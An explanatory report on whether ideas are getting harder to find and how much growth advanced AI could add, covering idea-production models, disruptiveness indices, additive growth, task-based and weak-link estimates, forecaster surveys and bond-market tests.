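Historical US data imply rough values for the exponents. Research productivity fell about 5 percent a year while TFP grew about 1.5 percent, which implies that 1 − φ is about 3 if λ is 1. Research effort grew 4.3 percent a year, so the formula gives TFP growth of 4.3 ÷ 3 = 1.4 percent, close to the actual rate. If the growth of research effort dropped to 1 percent a year, long-run TFP growth would fall to 0.33 percent. TFP growth would take about 21 years to fall halfway to that rate, so a finance ministry would find the decline hard to tell from a run of bad luck.

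The value of φ differs greatly between industries. For chips, 1 − φ is only about 0.2, the lowest in the study, even though research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. It fell so fast because better chips were worth the cost, so firms kept adding researchers. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore poor evidence that a field is nearly exhausted.

Jones uses the model to estimate how much of past growth could continue indefinitely. American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1950. He attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to longer schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people working, 0.3 to a better match between people and jobs as discrimination declined, and 0.7 to a rising share of workers doing research. All four sources have limits; schooling, for example, cannot keep getting longer forever. Only the remaining 0.3 points,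 which come from population growth, could continue indefinitely. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between the research share and population growth depends on an assumed value for how strongly research raises income.

Growth in the research workforce has already slowed. In the United States, it fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, leaving a fall from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. How much this helps the richest economies depends on how much Chinese research was new to the world rather than catching up, a question Jones leaves open.

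A shrinking research workforce would have a more drastic effect. If the number of researchers falls 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to about 100 years of work at today's level. That finite amount of research yields a finite number of ideas, so TFP approaches a ceiling and its growth fades to zero. (The long-run formula, which would give negative growth, does not apply here because people do not forget ideas when researchers retire.) If TFP starts out growing 1 percent a year, and λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 3 as before, the ceiling is 59 percent above today's level and growth falls to 0.28 percent after 50 years. Even with φ equal to 1, the most favourable case, TFP would never reach three times its present level.

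That outcome is not close, because a country can employ more researchers even while its population shrinks. Women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children in 2015–2020, too few to keep the population stable without immigration. But Jones notes that fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work full-time in research. He estimates that recruiting more researchers from China, India and other developing countries could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over the next century. More women could also become inventors, since they were less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. AI systems that could do research would also count as researchers in the model.

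### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Another way to look for a decline is to use citations to measure whether new work replaces older work or just adds to it. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) does this for 45 million scientific papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010.

Their measure, the CD index, scores the papers that cite a given paper or any of its references in the five years after it is published. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original but none of its references, which suggests that the original has made those references unnecessary. It scores −1 if it cites the original and any of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. For example, if six later papers cite only the original, two cite both, and two cite only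 the references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. For patents, it fell by 79 to 92 percent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the technology.

Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that gaps in the data caused most of this decline. If the database had lost the original paper's reference list in the example above, the two papers that cited only those references would drop out, the other eight would all score +1, and the index would rise from 0.4 to a perfect 1. Older papers are more likely to have lost their references. As record-keeping improved, false perfect scores became rarer, so the average would have fallen even if science had not changed. Holst and colleagues checked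 original documents and found that most of the papers with no recorded references did have some.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), the original team's reply, finds that the decline persists in the statistical model that Holst and colleagues designed to deal with the problem. It also finds that Holst and colleagues' data contained three times as many papers without references as the original team's data. The reply is good evidence that some decline is real, but it is weaker support for the original estimate of its size, because false perfect scores inflate the early averages from which the decline is measured.

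In February 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues published an inventory of 105 studies of the question, covering patents, products, legal cases, music and visual art as well as science. Most of the evidence points to a decline. The team includes all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, and many of the studies share the same databases or the same index, so they amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests. The most useful studies measure something other than citations, such as how often new firms displace old ones or how similar products are to each other.

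Average disruptiveness can also fall without a fall in the number of breakthroughs. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive American patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. Park and colleagues themselves found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed fairly steady. The number of important ideas probably matters more for economic growth than the average quality of everything published. But the research workforce has grown much larger, so a steady number of breakthroughs still means that research productivity has fallen, much as it has in the economic data.

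### Nature or the organisation of research?

None of these measures shows why research yields less. One explanation is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A related one, from a 2009 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones, is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. He found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams.

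Research productivity may also be falling for institutional reasons. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that American public research funding has fallen as a share of GDP. Drug companies may also be repeating each other's failures. If causes like these dominate, a government could raise research productivity by changing how it funds and organises science, but if the main cause is that new ideas are inherently harder to find, it would have to keep adding researchers to maintain the pace of innovation.

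Research productivity fell in fields with very different institutions, so it is hard to blame any single one. Public agencies pay for much crop research, whereas chip companies in several countries spent their own money and had a strong incentive to spend it well. But the recovery in new drugs after 2007 suggests that a long decline can partly reverse. The most likely explanation is that discovery gets harder within a field as knowledge accumulates, and that badly organised research makes the decline worse by an amount nobody has measured.

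### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, so researchers have to find ever larger absolute improvements to keep their measured productivity from falling. Some economists question this benchmark, for example in an Equitable Growth *Should-Read* comment on the 2017 draft. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

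In *Additive Growth* (2022), the New York University economist Thomas Philippon finds that TFP rises by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has gained about 0.025 every year since. That was growth of 2.5 percent at first, 1.25 percent after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1 percent after 60 years. On this view, the long American slowdown needs no special cause, because a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising total. In the euro area, however, Philippon finds that even the yearly gains have become smaller since the late 1990s.

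In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon tested the idea on American data from 1890 to 2022. They repeatedly forecast TFP ten years ahead with an additive model and a percentage model, using only earlier data to estimate the trend. They initially gave the additive model a 10 percent chance of being the better one. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by the end of the period that chance was close to 100 percent. The additive model's typical error was about a third smaller. The additive model also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries.

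A contributor to an online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* objects that percentage growth fits longer periods better, and that the recent result depends on how the models treat random errors. The second objection is weaker now, because the 2026 paper also compares simple forecasts without relying on the assumed spread of errors, and the additive model still forecasts better. The first is more serious because Philippon's own straight line breaks several times, with yearly gains becoming larger in the early nineteenth century and again around 1930. In the American estimates, they more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950. Neither model could have predicted that, so additive growth is a good guide only within a technological era, not to whether a new one is about to begin.

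Even if growth is additive, the problem that Bloom and colleagues found remains. Additive growth suggests that φ in the growth model is near zero, meaning that past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones. In that case, 23 times as much research should have produced much larger yearly gains, unless duplication wasted nearly all of the extra effort. But the gains have been roughly constant since the 1930s. Callum Jones and colleagues accept that their result does not explain this, and they suspect that formal research spending captures only part of what goes into innovation.

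Which model is right matters little for a ten-year budget. On Philippon's linear trend, American TFP is growing about 0.84 percent a year in 2026. If it keeps adding the same amount each year, it will be 25 percent higher in 30 years, compared with 29 percent at a constant percentage rate. Over 75 years, the increases would be 63 percent and 87 percent. The Social Security Trustees' long-run projections assume that output per hour grows at a constant percentage rate, so they would be too optimistic if TFP growth is additive, unless faster investment or a new technological era made up the difference.

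## How much growth could advanced AI add?

Serious estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 18 percent a year. The lowest assume that AI makes a limited set of tasks cheaper. The highest assume that machines eventually do all the work, and some also assume that this includes the research that leads to better machines. Between these extremes, estimates depend mostly on how much the tasks AI can't do limit the rest of the economy.

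Comparisons of these estimates often mix ten-year totals with annual rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a 25-fold gap between the best-known low and high figures, but the low figure, 0.71 percent, is a total for ten years, and the high one, 18 percent, is for a single year. As annual rates, they differ about 250-fold.

### Acemoglu's task model

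The low figure comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks and estimates how much cheaper AI will make them. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by 0.1 percent. In general:

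**gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

Acemoglu first published his estimate in April 2024. It multiplies four numbers:

- 0.199 is the share of the economy's work, by value, that AI could speed up. It comes from a 2023 assessment of language models by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.
- 0.23 is the fraction of that work that firms would find it profitable to automate within ten years, taken from a study of computer vision.
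- 0.27 is the average saving in labour costs, from one experiment with office workers writing documents and another with customer-service staff.
- 0.57 is labour's share of the cost of these tasks, since AI saves labour but not buildings or equipment.

The product is 0.0070, or about 0.7 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that this is the total gain over ten years, or only about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to below 0.55 percent because the early experiments had tested easy tasks, where it is clear what a good result looks like. He expects smaller savings in work such as diagnosing a patient or managing a classroom.

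The method still works in 2026, but several of the numbers are out of date. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumptions | Work AI can speed up | Fraction worth automating | Labour cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Cheaper AI | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% | 0.3 |
| Cheaper and more capable AI | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 7.2% | 0.7 |
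| The same, with twice as much work affected | 40% | 100% | 64% | 14.5% | 1.4 |

The second row reflects falling prices. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Much of the work that was too expensive to automate in 2024 is now cheap enough. But 100 percent is generous, because firms also have to connect AI to their systems, check its output and reorganise their staff, and the cost of doing so has not fallen as fast.

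The larger saving in the third row comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the leading models cut task times by 8 percent. The paper estimates that, with further progress, productivity would rise by 175 percent. It then uses 1.75 as the saving in Acemoglu's formula, without adjusting for work that is not worth automating, and gets a GDP gain of 19.9 percent. This is too high because a saving cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour costs 64 percent less per unit of output, and using that saving gives a GDP gain of 7.2 percent.

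The last row is only an illustration of how high this method's estimates can go. With generous numbers throughout, AI adds about 1.4 points a year, which is 20 times Acemoglu's estimate but still far below 18 percent. Most other estimates lie within the table's range or close to it. McKinsey's is 0.1 to 0.6 points a year, according to the comparison in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), and Goldman Sachs's is 1.5. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7. The Congressional Budget Office's allowance of 0.1 point is near the bottom of the range.

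### Weak links

Multiplying shares by savings works well when the savings are small. When they are large, the estimate must also account for how tasks depend on each other. Suppose an insurance company has ten people who read claims and ten who inspect the damage, and each team can handle 100 claims a week. If AI can read a million claims a week, the company still settles only 100, because the inspectors can't handle more. If it retrains the ten readers as inspectors, it can settle 200, but further improvements in reading won't raise that number.

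Economists call tasks like these complements, and they call the slowest one the weak link. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In the insurance example, σ is zero because more of one task can't make up for any shortage of another. At σ = 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited quantities. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, then

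**output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Under one set of assumptions, cognitive labour, meaning work a person could do remotely with a computer, accounts for about a third.

| Elasticity σ | GDP gain from unlimited software | GDP gain from unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

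Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reports the 19 percent figure and says a change of this size would take decades. Spread over 20 years, 19 percent comes to 0.9 percentage points a year.

The history of computing is good evidence that σ is below 1. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its falling price would have led firms to spend a much larger share of their money on it. But slides Jones presented in May 2026 show that information technology has stayed below 5 percent of the American economy since the 1980s.

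But the 19 percent leaves out any work the replaced workers would do next, because the formula holds all other work constant. If everyone in cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and was equally good at them, the labour available for those jobs would double, and with σ at 0.3 the gain would be 48 percent. That is an upper limit for a fixed stock of buildings and machines, since many of the people who moved, such as lawyers who became electricians, would work more slowly than those already in the job.

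These figures help in judging more dramatic forecasts. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030 and workers move out of cognitive occupations into others. With σ at 0.3, AI would have to take over nearly all cognitive work within about four years, and many of the people it replaced would have to find productive work elsewhere in that time.

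Weak links also affect growth over time, through Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheaper and spending moves to services where productivity barely improves. If productivity grows 6 percent a year in half the economy and 0.5 percent in the other half, overall growth is 3.25 percent. Once the faster part shrinks to a tenth of spending, overall growth falls to 1.05 percent, although neither part has slowed down.

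*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the importance economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the optimists' case against Jones and Tonetti, arguing that human labour is a weak link only while some essential work still needs people. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030 and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with energy rather than labour as the main constraint. The argument holds if such robots arrive, so the dispute is largely about timing.

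### If machines did everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what might happen as the last weak links disappear. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. The model ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time.

In the business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain too complex for machines. Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows about 2 percent a year. Machines can do every task after 20 years in the second scenario and after five years in the third. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large block of work and then progresses slowly. Wages collapse in the last three scenarios and recover only in the fourth, once firms have built enough new capital to make labour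 scarce again.

The 18 percent is the growth rate that the economy settles into after full automation. It follows from four assumed numbers:

**growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ reluctance to postpone consumption**

**= (0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18**

Machines worth $100 produce $50 a year, $10 worth wear out, and people reinvest much of the rest in more machines. Growth is fast because machines build machines, and no shortage of workers slows them down. But the growth rate is sensitive to how much the machines produce. If $100 of machines produced $30 a year instead of $50, growth would be 8 percent.

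The result also requires people to save 56 percent of what the economy produces. Jones and Tonetti assume that investment is 20 percent of GDP. At that rate, Korinek and Suh's automated economy would not grow, because new machines would only replace those that wore out. To grow 30 percent, it would have to invest 80 percent of its output. Saving might rise a great deal if most income went to a few rich owners of capital. Better technology, which the 18 percent calculation leaves out, would also let each machine produce more. Without higher saving or better technology, full automation does not guarantee explosive growth.

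Natural resources could also stop the process. Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for 10 percent of income. Each additional machine then has fewer minerals to work with and produces less, until building more is no longer worthwhile. Growth then ends unless technology keeps improving.

### If AI did the research

Better technology requires research, so the largest effects on growth would come from AI that does research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) explains when automation speeds up growth and when it does not. It starts with a simple model by Joseph Zeira in which σ is 1 and long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the share of tasks that still need people. If TFP grows 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks and 3 percent when they do two-thirds. But American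 growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century, even though machines took over many tasks.

Weak links can explain why growth might stay steady as automation spreads. As machines take over more tasks, a larger share of spending goes to automated goods, but those goods also become cheaper, which lowers that share. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects can balance, keeping growth steady even when people do almost none of the tasks themselves.

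The same reasoning applies to research. If the number of researchers grows 1 percent a year, the idea production formula gives long-run TFP growth of 0.33 percent a year. Suppose that AI takes over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, that σ is 0.5, and that there is plenty of computing power. Researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as increasing their number by another 2 percent a year. Long-run TFP growth triples to 1 percent a year, but it does not keep accelerating.

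For growth to explode, each round of improvement has to produce a larger one. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, and some of those machines do research that improves technology again. If R is the share of research tasks that machines do, P is their share of production tasks, and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones, Korinek and Suh's model implies explosive growth when

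**R ÷ ((1 − P) × (1 − φ)) > 1**

For the American economy, 1 − φ is about 3. In this version of the model, P equals capital's share of income, now about 0.4. If AI did all research, so that R was 1, the result would be 1 ÷ (0.6 × 3) = 0.56, and growth would speed up for a while but not explode. For growth to explode, machines would also have to do more than two-thirds of production. That condition is demanding, even though this version sets σ to 1 and so assumes there are no weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

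Jones and Tonetti combine weak links and automated research in one simulation. They calculate that U.S. total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less since 1950 if firms had automated no further tasks after that year. Past growth therefore came mainly from using machines for more kinds of work. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with a constant growth rate.

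In their second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. In the version Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040. In the March version, income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the model stops being usable before then. The simulation starts with growth of more than 4 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is not yet on this path.

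The weakest part of the study is its measure of past automation, which comes from asking ChatGPT when machines took over each task on a long list. If automation was actually half as fast as measured, the minimum gap between how quickly machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The simulations rely on that gap, so they are better evidence about how weak links work than about what will happen in 2040.

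### AI in research in 2026

AI can now do some research of the highest quality. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which included its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month that VP ≠ VNP, which had been a central open question about the difficulty of computation since the late 1970s. Economists can no longer assume that original thinking will remain a human bottleneck on growth.

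There is less agreement about whether AI is speeding up its own development. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a larger share of work led by Claude does not necessarily mean that the work is finished sooner.

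The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of the effect if AI did 26 percent of all research tasks in unlimited quantities. With σ at 0.3, research output would rise by 14 percent if the researchers AI replaced did no other research, and by 54 percent if they all moved to the remaining tasks. If TFP had been growing 1 percent a year, it would then grow between 1.1 and 1.5 percent, and the effect would fade as new ideas became harder to find. The rise from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in six months matters more than the 26 percent itself, because the gains become much larger when few human tasks remain.

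Google DeepMind's experience fits this pattern. Decrypt reported in October 2026 (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*) that the company had found its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment in its organisation. But The News International reported in November (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, had told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

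Both accounts could be true. AI may be supplying the extra research effort that a laboratory needs to keep its pace as ideas get harder to find, which would make it important to the work without speeding up progress. Conditions may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more optimistic than the data justified. The October finding is stronger evidence because it compares the pace of progress with that of earlier years.

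### Laboratories, factories and regulated industries

Success in mathematics carries over best to work that a computer can check. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on October 18 and had a version in Lean, a proof-checking language, the next day. Software and chip design share some of these advantages because engineers can test a program or simulate a circuit at little cost, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works.

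A laboratory experiment cannot finish until cells have grown, and a clinical trial cannot finish until patients have had time to recover or fall ill. Suppose a new drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and review. If AI cut discovery to a day, the drug would still take eight years. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If one in five drugs entering trials succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that AI can predict protein structures in hours instead of months, but that drug approval times had not shortened and American patents per researcher had not clearly changed.

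Factories can use AI's designs and schedules immediately, but a better design raises output only after someone builds the equipment. Machines that do physical work must also be reliable in unexpected conditions. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005. Robots that learn new tasks quickly would shorten such delays, though firms would still have to manufacture and pay for them.

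Getting permission to use AI can also be a weak link in regulated industries. AI Frontiers notes that a hospital that wants to use AI to read scans has to deal with device approval, insurance payments, professional licensing and the question of who pays when the software misses a tumour. It attributes the gap between Goldman Sachs's estimate and the OECD's estimate of only about 0.5 points a year largely to how quickly each expects the economy to overcome such obstacles. Much of a job can also remain after AI learns the best-known part of it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports that the United States now has more of them, at higher pay, because they do much more than read scans.

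## Can forecasters or financial markets tell which future is coming?

Forecasters and financial markets can tell which future is coming only to a limited extent. Economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but their median forecast is that the American economy will keep growing by about 2.5 percent a year. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but most correctly predicted that it would not have changed GDP much by now. Bond prices are harder to interpret, because long-term interest rates have fallen around major AI releases and economists can explain this by either slower or faster growth.

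### What forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of expectations is by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average to answer the questions.

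Respondents forecast the economy as they expected it to turn out, and again under three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Economists gave this a probability of 39 percent.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Economists gave this 47 percent.
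- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this 14 percent, and every other group also thought it the least likely of the three.

AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth in percent, with the two groups of AI experts combined.

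| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5 percent with nine official and private forecasts. Eight were lower, ranging from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. But even the economists' forecast for rapid progress is far below the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation. The United States has previously grown as fast as the economists forecast for rapid progress. Its last ten-year period with growth above 3.5 percent was 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

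Economists most often said that such capable AI would add little to growth because new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

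The sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 completed the survey. The economists among them were younger and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers had tried to recruit. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results. Even with a larger sample, the main problem would be that nobody has seen an economy with AI like that in the rapid scenario, so everyone is reasoning from older technologies.

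Better knowledge of AI would not remove much of the disagreement about growth. Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz point out in Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* that different views of what AI will do to the economy account for roughly 16 percent of the variance in the survey's forecasts of GDP growth in 2030. Different views of how capable AI will be account for only about a fiftieth as much. By a rough calculation from the surveyed economists' median answers, raising the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and changing nothing else would raise their expected growth to 2030 only from 2.5 to about 2.8 percent.

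### The record so far

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved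 one in September 2026.

These errors are less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and many of his own forecasts assumed something between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made that assumption would have been wrong on test after test for the same reason. Some forecasters overestimated the pace instead. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an extremely fast path to superhuman AI. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had described. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

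Forecasts of the economy have done better. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have not been any. Superforecasters did underestimate AI companies' sales. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about these sales and still be right about growth.

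Forecasters' underestimates of AI's abilities are therefore weak evidence that their growth forecasts are also too low. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, a person can consistently expect AI to improve quickly and to spread through the economy slowly. It would be stronger evidence if businesses adopted AI faster than forecasters expected, and there is a little evidence that they have. Most forecasters in a panel Todd took part in thought people would use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

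AI adoption is also a better indicator than unemployment of which scenario is coming. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz observe that the surveyed economists expect similar unemployment in 2030 however fast AI improves, but expect the share of working hours in which people use AI to differ greatly with the pace of improvement.

### The interest-rate test

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have reason to think carefully about the future. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates to tell whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

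Suppose people come to expect that they will be much richer in 20 years. An additional dollar will matter less to them then than it does today, so they save less now or borrow more, which pushes up the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. Economists summarise this as:

**real interest rate = impatience + (growth of consumption per person ÷ willingness to shift consumption over time)**

Impatience is the annual return people would require to postpone spending if their incomes were not going to change. Willingness to shift consumption measures how readily they change the timing of their spending in response to interest rates. If impatience is 1 percent, expected growth is 2 percent and willingness is 1, the real interest rate is 1 + (2 ÷ 1) = 3 percent. If people expected growth of 10 percent, the rate would be 11 percent, an increase of 8 percentage points. With a willingness of 0.5, the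 same change in expected growth would raise the rate by 16 points.

Fear that AI will kill everyone should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they do not expect to see. Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were greatly underestimating how soon it would come.

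A third possibility is that investors considered a transformation possible but unlikely. If they saw a 10 percent chance that people in 30 years will be so rich that a dollar is worth almost nothing to them, they would pay about 10 percent less for a bond that repays in 30 years. Spread over the life of the bond, that discount adds only 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50 percent chance would add 2.3 points. A 14 percent chance of growth being 1 point higher, which is close to what the surveyed economists expect, would add little more than 0.1 points and be hard to detect.

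Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth can take different forms. If it mostly brings new products, such as cures for diseases that are untreatable today, people may want to save more to afford them, even though they expect to be richer.

Interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote, but apparently not because of AI. "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of r*, the natural rate of interest, have increased by about 1 percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch took four daily estimates based on bond prices and added up the changes in the three days around each major AI release. The total was a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, when it should have been a rise if news about AI had caused the increase.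 This method would miss any effect of AI that investors absorbed gradually between releases. News about the federal budget explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch describe the rest as a puzzle.

### Why yields fall when AI improves

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that bond yields fall around AI releases. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields on some long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage point on average, starting two or three weeks before the release, and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

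To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they adjusted for the number of bonds they examined, random dates produced a result this strong only about 4 percent of the time for the period within 15 trading days of a release. Within 30 trading days the figure was 13 percent, which is not strong evidence. The share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several of these companies use, did not move consistently around the releases, which is odd if investors were learning something important about AI.

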